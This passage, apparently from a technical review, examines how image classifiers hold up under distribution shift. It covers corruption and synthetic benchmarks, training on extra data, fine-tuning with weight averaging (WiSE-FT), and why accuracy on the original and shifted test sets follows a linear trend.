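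| Test images | Ordinary | Trained with noise | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 | 47.9 | 58.8 |

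The averages in the last row hide most of this. Noise training raises the average over all 12 corruptions by 6.5 points, but three of them are kinds of noise, and the average gain on the other nine is 0.3 points. A score on a corruption benchmark depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes.

The frequency account would also explain the large negative correlations for fog and contrast in the video column. Adversarially trained networks do better than their accuracy predicts on the worst frames but do poorly on low-frequency corruptions like these, so the two measures are negatively correlated across all the models.

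Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies is not enough to make a network robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as real fog at every frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves but much worse on fog, with accuracy falling from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, which hold most of a photograph's content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) gives a similar reason, that such noise destroys the normal statistics of natural images.

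More varied training avoids some of the trade-off. AutoAugment beat ordinary training on all but one of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, even without its brightness and contrast operations, which were removed because they overlap with the test. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding wave patterns to AugMix made a CIFAR-10 network far less sensitive to perturbations at every frequency. But those perturbations were also wave patterns, so this may be another case of a network doing well on what it trained on.

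The results from Yin and colleagues explain why training on corruptions has narrow benefits, but they tested no natural shifts. Applying their results to new photographs is therefore an inference, though it seems reasonable for ImageNetV2. When an object appears at an unusual angle or next to unfamiliar things, the change isn't confined to one band of frequencies, so learning to ignore a band would not help.

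### Renditions as a counterexample

Robustness to corruptions is a better guide on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions. The correlations across all the non-standard models are still low, at 0.35 for corruptions and 0.30 for PGD attacks. But among interventions without adversarial training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 for corruptions, which would account for 58% of the variance.

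They seem to have chosen this group after seeing the trend in the plot, and choosing a group that way tends to inflate a correlation. Two DeepAugment networks with very high values on both measures may also contribute a lot to it. Still, the link has support beyond the correlation, since adding DeepAugment and AugMix to a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on renditions but not on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The failure on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet therefore does not extend to every natural shift.

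### SI-Score

Corruption scores may mostly repeat what ImageNet accuracy already shows. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 families each of 39 models belonged to, using ImageNet accuracy alone or with other robustness scores added. Most scores barely improved the guesses. The most useful ones came from other datasets or from video, not from altered or recollected ImageNet images. This evidence is limited, because 39 models are few and telling families apart isn't the same as predicting robustness. A better synthetic test might also track natural shifts more closely than the existing ones do.

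The team then built SI-Score, which changes an object's place in the scene instead of the image quality. Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-SCORE*, describe how it works. They cut 614 objects in 62 classes out of real photographs and pasted them onto 867 plain backgrounds, varying one property at a time:

- **Size:** from 1% to 100% of the image area, in steps of 1%.
- **Location:** 441 positions on a grid, with the object at 20% of the image area.
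- **Rotation:** 18 angles, at each of four sizes.

This makes 611,608 images. Each location score is a model's accuracy at one position as a percentage of its accuracy at its best position, so a generally better classifier does not automatically score higher.

The dataset revealed differences between models that would not show up in overall accuracy. Vision transformers kept more of their accuracy near the edges of the image than ResNets with similar ImageNet accuracy. Yung and colleagues suspect that ResNets lose more because convolutional networks add zeros around an image's border. CLIP was slightly less sensitive to location than a ResNet-50 that scored over ten points higher on ImageNet. Djolonga and colleagues found that models became less sensitive to all three properties as model size and training set size increased.

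Changes in object position and angle are more like the differences between real photographs than noise or blur are. But Yung and colleagues did not test whether models that do well on SI-Score also do better than their accuracy predicts on a set such as ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in unusual poses. That comparison would test how well SI-Score can substitute for real photographs.

### CNS-Bench

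Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make more realistic shifts of adjustable strength. The procedure has four steps:

1. Tune the generator's text input for each class so that its pictures resemble ImageNet's.
2. For each class and shift, train a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) that pushes the picture from, say, "ostrich" towards "ostrich in heavy snow".
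3. Add these to the generator's own weights with strength s, θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA, and raise s in steps. The adapter stays off early in the generation process, which keeps the layout of the picture roughly the same.
4. Remove pictures that no longer show the right class, using an automatic filter.

The resulting dataset has 192,168 images across 100 classes and 14 shifts: eight artistic styles and six weather conditions. Because each picture appears at several strengths of a shift, the team could record a classifier's failure point, the lowest strength at which it misclassifies the picture.

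The tests covered more than 40 classifiers. Failures increased gradually as snow got heavier, but in the cartoon style many occurred suddenly at a strength of 1.5, perhaps because classifiers began to label the images "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. Rankings sometimes changed with strength. An ordinary vision transformer lost less accuracy than the models compared with it when the painting effect was weak, but more when it was strong. Averaging over strengths would hide this change.

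Larger models generally lost less accuracy. To test whether size itself was responsible, Dünkel and colleagues correlated size with shifted accuracy in one family of transformers, DeiT3, while holding in-distribution accuracy fixed. The correlation was −0.358, so larger models did no better at equal accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues therefore attribute the whole advantage to higher accuracy, but with only five sizes in the family, the evidence is suggestive at best. All five models also score 91% or 92% on the generated pictures with no shift, so the explanation works only if accuracy on real ImageNet photographs is what matters.

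The evidence that CNS-Bench resembles natural shifts comes from two smaller experiments. In one, the team trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a dataset of real photographs with labelled weather conditions, and tested it on both real and generated weather. Its accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then fell, but remained above its accuracy on the real ones. The team attributes this gap to real bad-weather photographs also differing in image quality, size and noise. These differences limit OOD-CV as a measure of weather alone, and they are also a reason to expect natural shifts to be harder than any test that changes one thing at a time.

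In the other experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an even mix of generated and ImageNet images. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.1%, so the gain can't come from better in-distribution accuracy. Training on synthetic images did help on unmodified ones. But they had taken their eight styles mainly from ImageNet-R, and renditions were already the natural shift where synthetic training helped most. Neither experiment tests whether models that beat the trend on CNS-Bench also beat it on new photographs like those in ImageNetV2.

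### What synthetic tests are still good for

Taori and colleagues worried that others might use their results to argue against further work on synthetic robustness, which they say they did not intend. Adversarial examples are a security problem whether or not they resemble anything in nature. Yin and colleagues found that adding one strong wave pattern could reduce ImageNet accuracy to below 10% while people could still recognise the objects. An attacker would not need access to the network's weights to do this.

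Synthetic tests are also useful when the damage is known in advance. If a system will receive heavily compressed images, a test with JPEG compression measures the relevant accuracy directly, and training on compressed images may well improve it. Because the tester controls exactly what changes, a synthetic test can isolate one weakness, such as poor accuracy near the image border, which would be hard to separate from others in a set of new photographs.

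Graded tests such as CNS-Bench can help developers of self-driving cars estimate how quickly a classifier gets worse as snow gets heavier. The OOD-CV comparison is a reason to treat such estimates as optimistic until they have been checked on photographs of real snow.

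## Larger and more varied training sets

Training on photographs from other sources as well as ImageNet sometimes makes a network more accurate on new photographs than its ordinary accuracy predicts, while altering ImageNet's own photographs during training rarely does. Among networks at least as accurate as a plain ResNet-50 in the study by Taori and colleagues, the twelve that most exceeded their predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 all had extra training data. But the best of them exceeded its predicted accuracy by only about two percentage points, and some networks trained on many times the usual number of images did no better than predicted.

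### Where the extra images and labels came from

A billion photographs are too many for people to check, so the largest collections rely on labels that take less work to collect. The Instagram images are labelled with users' hashtags, which may name something that isn't in the picture. Google's software labelled the 300 million JFT images using signals such as the text on surrounding web pages, and made many mistakes.

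Another approach needs no labels for the new images. A network trained on ImageNet, called the teacher, predicts a label for each image, and a second network is trained on those predictions. Six networks in the study were trained this way on Flickr images from the YFCC collection, and NoisyStudent on images from JFT. The training of five others combined a teacher's predictions with Instagram hashtags.

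ImageNet-21k, the full database of almost 22,000 classes, is much smaller, but people checked its labels. Some networks were trained on all of it and others on only part, such as a subset with 11,000 classes.

Developers then fine-tuned most of these networks, which here means training them further on the usual 1,000 classes. The table covers all 30.

| Extra data | Source of labels | Networks | ImageNet (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
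|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Hashtags | 6 ResNeXt-101s | 82.7 to 86.4 | +0.95 to +1.59 |
| Instagram | Hashtags and a teacher | 5 ResNets and ResNeXts | 73.3 to 84.3 | +1.19 to +1.74 |
| YFCC | Teacher | 6 ResNets and ResNeXts | 72.6 to 81.8 | +0.30 to +1.24 |
| JFT | Teacher | NoisyStudent | 88.3 | +1.11 |
| JFT | Software | ResNet-101 | 79.2 | −0.23 |
| ImageNet, 11,000 classes | People | ResNet-152 | 76.2 | +2.09 |
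| ImageNet-21k | People | BN-Inception | 65.2 | +1.78 |
| ImageNet-21k | People | 5 BiT-M ResNets | 80.4 to 85.2 | −1.35 to −0.31 |
| Part of ImageNet-21k | People | 3 dual-path networks | 77.0 to 79.8 | −0.47 to −0.20 |
| Part of OpenImages | Software, partly checked by people | ResNet-101 | 78.3 | +0.04 |

The Instagram results are the most convincing. All 11 networks are about a point or more above the line, and very few standard networks are that far above it. Sampling error could explain any one of these values, but it is unlikely to explain all 11, even though the networks are closely related and were tested on the same 10,000 images.

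One ResNeXt-101 design appears in four versions, which can be compared without differences in architecture. Its ρ is −0.34 with ImageNet alone, +0.73 with YFCC, +1.19 with Instagram and a teacher, and +1.59 with Instagram hashtags only. The last version is also 3.4 points more accurate on ImageNet than the first. Given the slope that Recht and colleagues found, it should be nearly six points more accurate on ImageNetV2. About two-thirds of that gain comes from its higher ImageNet accuracy, and the rest is effective robustness.

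The network with the highest ρ, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes, scores two points lower on ImageNet than a plain ResNet-152. It would also score about half a point lower on ImageNetV2 by the same straight-line formula, so its relative robustness is slightly negative.

Training on more images does not guarantee a high ρ either. The JFT-trained ResNet-101 was trained on more than 200 times as many images as a standard network and is slightly below the line. The BiT-M networks were trained on about ten times as many as a standard network, and one of them has the lowest ρ of any non-standard model in the study. However, the study has no BiT network trained on ImageNet alone, so BiT's design or training recipe may be responsible for these low values.

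*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) later found a similar maximum gain with a different set of networks. It fitted a line to the accuracies of 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared 55 pretrained and fine-tuned networks with that line. Some of the 55 were far above the line on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, but none was more than 1.80 points above it on ImageNetV2.

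### NoisyStudent and the remaining drop

NoisyStudent has the highest ImageNet accuracy in the 2020 study, at 88.3%. The line predicts that a network this accurate will score 79.7% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 8.6 points, but NoisyStudent scores 80.8%, a drop of 7.5 points. Its effective robustness is therefore 1.1 points, about an eighth of what it would need to do equally well on both test sets. Taori and colleagues describe this as the best case among the models trained on extra data.

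The prediction is somewhat uncertain because it extends the line past the standard networks in the study, none of which scores above 84.7%. The fraction also attributes the whole drop to the network. If the statistical correction by Engstrom and colleagues is right, most of the usual drop comes from harder images, and NoisyStudent has recovered a larger share of the accuracy that a better network could regain.

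As with NoisyStudent's results on video, it is unclear how much its size, its extra images and its teacher's predicted labels each contributed. The JFT-trained ResNet-101 used images from the same collection with their automatic labels and did not benefit, but it is much smaller, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the labels.

### Renditions and sketches

Extra data makes a far bigger difference on paintings, toys and other renditions. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues report a ρ of up to 29.1 for networks trained on extra data, compared with 22.7 for the best adversarially trained network and 11.2 for DeepAugment with AugMix. Several Instagram-trained networks and NoisyStudent score well above the rest on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Networks trained on YFCC or ImageNet-21k do much worse, and several have a ρ near or below zero.

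The figures from Bhojanapalli and colleagues in the architecture section show the same contrast for a single model design. Pretraining their largest ResNet on JFT instead of ImageNet-21k added 28.8 points on ImageNet-R but only 2.5 on ImageNet.

These gains may not show that the networks generalise better. Unlike ImageNet's annotators, Instagram's users had no instructions to leave out paintings and drawings. If the extra data contains many such renditions, ImageNet-R no longer tests how a network handles an unfamiliar kind of image. Taori's team asked the makers of the Instagram collection how many renditions it contains, but had no figures when the paper came out. They suggest reading the result as lying between two extremes, in which the collection has either many renditions or almost none.

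CLIP lost most of its advantage under shift when Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained it on natural images alone, which suggests that the advantage came mainly from training on images similar to those in the tests. A classifier that needs to recognise drawings can still be trained on a collection that includes them, but the source of the advantage matters a great deal for predicting how the classifier will handle a change that its training data did not include.

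### More images from the same source

Instagram's images differ from ImageNet's in content and labels as well as number. To isolate the effect of number, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images. The smallest subset had about 40 images per class. Accuracy fell on both the original test set and ImageNetV2, but the networks stayed on the line.

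The team then removed whole classes from the training set, leaving 500, 250 or 125 of the original 1,000, and tested every network on the 125 classes common to all the training sets. This again changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

Miller and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of its training images and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a later reconstruction of the test set. The line fitted to their full collection of models still explained 99% of the variance.

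More images from the same source therefore seem to raise accuracy without raising effective robustness, at least over this range. A random half of ImageNet contains the same kinds of photographs as the whole, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of adding new kinds. It also covers only training sets smaller than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues suggest that extra images might begin to help once a network's accuracy on the original test set is close to its limit, but none of the networks in this experiment came close. They measured effective robustness here only on ImageNetV2, so the results on ObjectNet or the video stills could differ.

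### Dataset size and training time

Djolonga and colleagues tested training sets larger than ImageNet. Larger datasets usually mean longer training, so they varied dataset size and training length separately. They drew subsets of 1.28, 2.6, 5.2, 9 and 13 million images from ImageNet-21k and combined each with five training lengths, from about 113,000 to 1.1 million steps. They did the same with subsets of JFT. For each combination, they trained a ResNet-50 and a much larger ResNet-101x3, then fine-tuned both on ImageNet.

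With the ImageNet-21k images, the bigger network's error rate on the shifted test sets was 20% to 30% lower after the longest training on the largest set than after the shortest training on the smallest. These are relative reductions, so a 25% cut would lower an error rate of 40% to 30%. The gains were smallest on the YouTube stills. Training for 1.1 million steps gave worse results than stopping at 457,000 unless the network had all 13 million images, probably because the network overfitted the smaller sets. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the larger network cut errors by another 5% to 20%.

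The study measures error rates, not effective robustness, so higher ImageNet accuracy could account for some or all of these gains. Djolonga and colleagues write that scale improves results under shift far more than it improves ImageNet accuracy, which would imply a higher ρ. Taori's team tested a BiT-M network with the same ResNet-101x3 design, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned by the same recipe. Its ρ on ImageNetV2 is −1.35, which is evidence against a higher ρ on that test set. Scale's advantage beyond what accuracy predicts must then come mainly from other test sets.

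Image resolution can produce a similar advantage without any new data. During training, software crops images at random and enlarges the crops, so objects look bigger than they do in testing. Djolonga and colleagues found that testing at a higher resolution, or briefly retraining with the same cropping as in the test, considerably raised most networks' accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The retraining added little on ImageNet. Developers often use a higher resolution when they fine-tune networks that were trained on extra data. If these networks outperform ordinary ones at the standard resolution, part of the gain may come from the image size rather than the data.

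### Variety or quantity

Taori and colleagues attribute the gains to "more diverse" training data, but they did not measure diversity. Their large collections differ from ImageNet in size, labels and content all at once.

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) changed properties of the pretraining data one at a time. Networks pretrained on more images were more robust after fine-tuning. Finer labels, such as separate breeds instead of "dog", also helped, but not as much. Greater variety within each class made no difference when the number of images and the set of labels stayed fixed. Equal numbers of photographs from ImageNet and the nature site iNaturalist worked about equally well. Even pretraining on computer-generated fractal patterns was better than no pretraining, and using realistic pictures from an image generator narrowed the gap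 between fractals and photographs.

This is evidence against variety as a general explanation, but the researchers tested only one kind of variety. They included more subclasses, such as more breeds under the label "dog", which does not necessarily add paintings, unusual viewpoints or pictures taken at night.

The content of the extra images seems to matter in the experiments by Miller and colleagues. They compared networks trained from scratch on a task with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the same task. Pretraining raised accuracy on both the original and the shifted test sets. On CIFAR-10.2 and on satellite images from later years, the pretrained networks fell on the same line relating original to shifted accuracy as the networks trained from scratch. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks followed a different line.

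Miller and colleagues suspect that viewpoint explains the difference. Each wildlife camera is fixed in one position, so the original training set has few viewpoints, whereas ImageNet has many. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so ImageNet's range of viewpoints would not help in the same way. This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison is also rough, because the line for the wildlife networks trained from scratch accounts for only 54% of the variance. In addition, the strength of weight decay in fine-tuning affected where the pretrained networks fell.

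If the conjecture is right, extra photographs help in much the same way as augmentation, when they vary the property that the shift changes. The large gains on renditions and the small gains on ImageNetV2 would both fit.

The extra training data may include some test images. YFCC and ImageNetV2 both come from Flickr, and Taori and colleagues report no search for duplicates. But overlap is unlikely to explain much of the ImageNetV2 results. Nearly all the original validation images also come from Flickr, and copies of those in the training data would raise in-distribution accuracy and so lower ρ. The YFCC networks also tend to have lower ρ than the Instagram networks, the opposite of what heavy overlap with Flickr would produce. Overlap is a greater risk for training sets that developers gather from the web after a test set has appeared there.

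### How the advantage fades in fine-tuning

Nearly all the networks in these comparisons had finished fine-tuning, but Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned JFT-pretrained BiT ResNets on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. They also fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.

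The pretrained networks rose well above the line during fine-tuning, then fell back towards it. Networks that started from random weights never rose much above it. By the end of fine-tuning, the largest BiT network had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, though it kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. In the 2020 study, fully trained networks that had used extra data also tend to have more effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R than on ImageNetV2.

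Effective robustness can disappear in this way even while the network improves on both test sets. Suppose that halfway through fine-tuning, a network scores 70% on the original images and 60% under the shift. The invented line from the first section predicts 56.5% under the shift, so ρ is +3.5. At the end of fine-tuning, the network scores 80% and 68%. The line now predicts 67.9%, so ρ is only +0.1. The network is eight points more accurate under the shift, but any standard network with 80% accuracy on the original images would do about as well.

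At its peak, a pretrained network makes noticeably different mistakes from standard ones. Andreassen and colleagues found that such networks correctly classified about 10% of the images that every standard network in their comparison got wrong. The peak was higher for bigger networks. It also rose with the share of JFT used for pretraining but levelled off at the largest shares, perhaps because the team kept the number of training steps fixed. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

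Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, which was possible because ImageNet's classes cover those of CIFAR-10. These networks formed a separate line, with a smaller drop in accuracy from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2. Training on CIFAR-10 images therefore seems to cause part of the usual drop, by making a network rely on patterns that hold only in that dataset. The remaining drop suggests that the CIFAR-10.2 images are harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both sets.

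Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the advantage, but none combined high effective robustness with high accuracy. Training only the final layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged, did not prevent the loss. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods and found that final-layer training had the lowest accuracy on images from other domains, averaging 61%, compared with 73% when every layer was trainable. That study did not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so the networks with only the final layer trained may have been less accurate on images of all kinds.

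### Averaging the weights from before and after

A simple method keeps much more of the advantage. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

θ₀ stands for all the weights of the pretrained network, θ₁ for the same weights after fine-tuning, and α for the share given to the fine-tuned version. At α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single network of the usual size, so it takes no longer to run. The team calls the method WiSE-FT.

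Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a poor network, and if the two were trained separately, the result can be no better than a network with random weights. Averaging apparently works here because the second network's training started from the first network's weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights, though they could not fully explain why. When only the final layer changes, averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the two networks' outputs, which helps because the networks make different mistakes.

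Most of their tests used CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing them with short captions such as "a photo of a lemon". The table shows what happens to one large version of CLIP when developers retrain its final layer on ImageNet.

| Test set | CLIP without fine-tuning (%) | Final layer retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 |
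| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 |

Without fine-tuning, CLIP is nearly six points above the ImageNetV2 line, according to the formula from Recht and colleagues. The interpretation of this result is open to dispute because CLIP's training images did not come from ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy is therefore not CLIP's in-distribution accuracy, and a different reference test set could give a different ρ.

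Fine-tuning does more harm here than in the invented example. The retrained network gains nine points on ImageNet but loses two to five points on four of the five shifted sets. It improves on only one shifted set, ImageNetV2, which is the most like ImageNet, and Andreassen and colleagues found that a CLIP network with a retrained final layer had no effective robustness left on that set.

Averaging more than recovers these losses. Wortsman and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on the five shifted sets by four to six points compared with earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. They also tested it on six other shifts, always with α = 0.5. The gains below are relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

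| Shifted test set | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|
| Satellite images from later years | 3.5 |
| New wildlife cameras | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 23.2 |

Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.3 points and often rose. Where the change was small, the line predicts almost the same accuracy under shift as before, so nearly all of the gain under shift counts as effective robustness. Few other methods have raised accuracy on so many natural shifts with so little loss on the original test sets.

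The method works only if the pretrained network already has an advantage to preserve, but that network does not have to be CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues saw similar trends with a vision transformer pretrained on JFT using labels instead of captions. Others have since applied the same averaging to language models, as in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025).

Choosing α could be difficult, because the best value for an unfamiliar shift is impossible to know without labelled images from it. However, 0.5 was close to the best value in many of the team's experiments. The problem is worse with ordinary fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes to settings such as the learning rate could greatly affect CLIP's accuracy under shift, and that they could not identify the best settings from ImageNet accuracy alone. Andreassen and colleagues had found that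 their BiT networks were not very sensitive to such settings, so the risk may depend on the pretrained model.

The CLIP scores in the table are about five years old, and the best classifiers in 2026 can do at least as well. CLIP correctly classified 77.2% of the photographs in ImageNet-A without any training on ImageNet's labels, so the older results on that test set already look outdated. Scores on ImageNetV2 have changed less. NoisyStudent had already reached 80.8% in 2020, well above the retrained CLIP network's 75.9%, mostly because NoisyStudent is more accurate on ImageNet itself.

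## Where the linear trend holds, where it breaks, and why

Effective robustness is meaningful only where standard models follow a clear trend between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues found such trends for ImageNet models on several natural test sets. Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models and several other kinds of images. They found a very precise trend on most of their datasets, but on a few, original accuracy poorly predicted accuracy under the shift.

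### Trends beyond ImageNet

The procedure was the same for each pair of datasets:

1. Train many models on images from one source, varying the architecture, the number of training images, the optimiser and the random seed.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from that source and on the shifted images.
3. Plot the two accuracies against each other on probit axes and fit a line.

The models ranged from vision transformers to much older methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. R² measures how well the line fits.

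| Training data → shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10, a separate benchmark | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 → the same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
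| CIFAR-10 → the same test images, brightened | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects → other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW, satellite images → later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam → new wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam → new wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The result on satellite images is the most useful in practice. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018, yet the linear trend fits nearly as well as it does for a rebuilt benchmark.

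Earlier theory gave no reason to expect this. It mostly supplied bounds of the form

|acc₁(f) − acc₂(f)| ≤ d,

where d measures the distance between the two distributions. Since some models lose 14 points on ImageNetV2, d must be at least that large. The bound then allows a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet to score anything from 66% to 94% on the new images, while real models with the same ImageNet accuracy differ by a point or two.

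### Changes that move a model along the line

Miller and colleagues then varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings one at a time on CIFAR-10 and tested the resulting models on CIFAR-10.2. They also tested networks after every epoch of training. In each case, as in their experiment with smaller training sets, the line they had already fitted to the full collection accounted for 99% of the variance. They got the same result when they repeated the experiments on CINIC-10, artificial fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images.

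A new method often comes with a longer training schedule or a larger network than its baseline. On these datasets, such changes raise accuracy without changing effective robustness (ρ), which makes comparisons of methods by ρ easier to trust. The main exception is pretraining on other images, which can change ρ.

The simplest way to build a model that lies off the line is to replace some of a classifier's answers with random guesses, but the resulting model is useless. If a classifier scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, replacing half its answers with random guesses among the 1,000 classes lowers its scores to about 40% and 34%. Judging by AlexNet and the Fisher vectors, an ordinary model with 40% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 28% on ImageNetV2, so the altered classifier has a ρ of about +6 percentage points.

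This is because mixing in guesses moves a model along a straight line in raw percentages, but the trend is straight only on the stretched axes. A poorly trained network may make extra mistakes on all kinds of images, much as if it sometimes guessed. That could be why several such ResNet-50s in the 2020 study lie about a percentage point above the ImageNetV2 line.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

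Camelyon17 consists of small patches of scanned microscope slides of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the task is to tell whether a patch contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that is not in the training data and stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%.

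This spread is far too wide for a useful trend line. It remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce it, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. A ρ calculated on this dataset would mean little, and the same variability had already made Koh and colleagues' comparison of training losses less clear.

Part of the cause may be that patches from one slide look much alike. A model that handles one slide's stain poorly will fail on thousands of patches, so the test set has fewer independent examples than patches. To check this, the team made CIFAR-10 training and test sets from a few original images and many altered copies of each. Repetitive test sets increased the variation in accuracy under distribution shift much more than repetitive training sets did.

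### Gaussian noise

The trend also fails for one of the simplest synthetic shifts. When the team added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel value of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. Real photographs lack this independence, since neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. When the added noise had the same covariance (pattern of variances and correlations) as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. The team tried this second kind of noise because they thought, based on a mathematical model of the trend, that it would restore the linear relationship.

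### A Gaussian model of the trend

The model has two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1. An "image" x is a list of d numbers, drawn from a cloud of points centred at μ for one class and at −μ for the other:

x | y ~ N(yμ, σ²I).

The identity matrix I means that the cloud spreads equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ. The shifted data have the same form but a different centre and spread:

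μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α rescales the difference between the classes, γ rescales the spread, and β moves the centre along Δ, a random vector of length 1.

A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θᵀx. Its accuracy follows in three steps:

1. The answer is right when y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖.
2. The accuracy is therefore Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so probit(acc₁) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖).
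3. Substituting the shifted centre and spread gives

probit(acc₂) = (α/γ) · probit(acc₁) + (β/γσ) · (θᵀΔ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how far the random direction Δ happens to point along θ. In d dimensions that component is typically about 1/√d, because a random direction has little in common with any fixed one. Miller and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most

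(β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

Suppose α = 0.7 and γ = 1. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the original data should then score about 81.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% should score 94.8%. If β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the 95% bound on the deviation from 81.5% is about four percentage points when d is 100 and a tenth of a point when d is 100,000.

The line depends on several assumptions, and the team describes what happens when each fails:

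- **The shift does not depend on the classifiers.** If an adversary picks Δ after seeing them, classifiers with equal ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracy under the shift. Adversarial attacks on images have the same effect.
- **The training data hold no information about the shift.** Pretraining data may contain images that vary along Δ, and a network that learned from them could lie above the line.
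- **The covariance changes only by a constant factor.** If the original cloud is wider in some directions than others, adding equal noise in every direction breaks the trend.

In a hypothetical example, one classifier relies on a feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and another on a feature with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and so an accuracy of 84%. Adding noise with variance 1 lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81% and the second's to 67%, because the second feature is much smaller in scale. If the noise variance is instead proportional to each feature's variance, both accuracies fall by the same amount.

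Photographs resemble the unequal case because their broad areas of light and dark vary far more than their fine detail. Two networks with equal accuracy can differ in how much they use the faint detail that pixel noise destroys, which agrees with the frequency experiments by Yin and colleagues.

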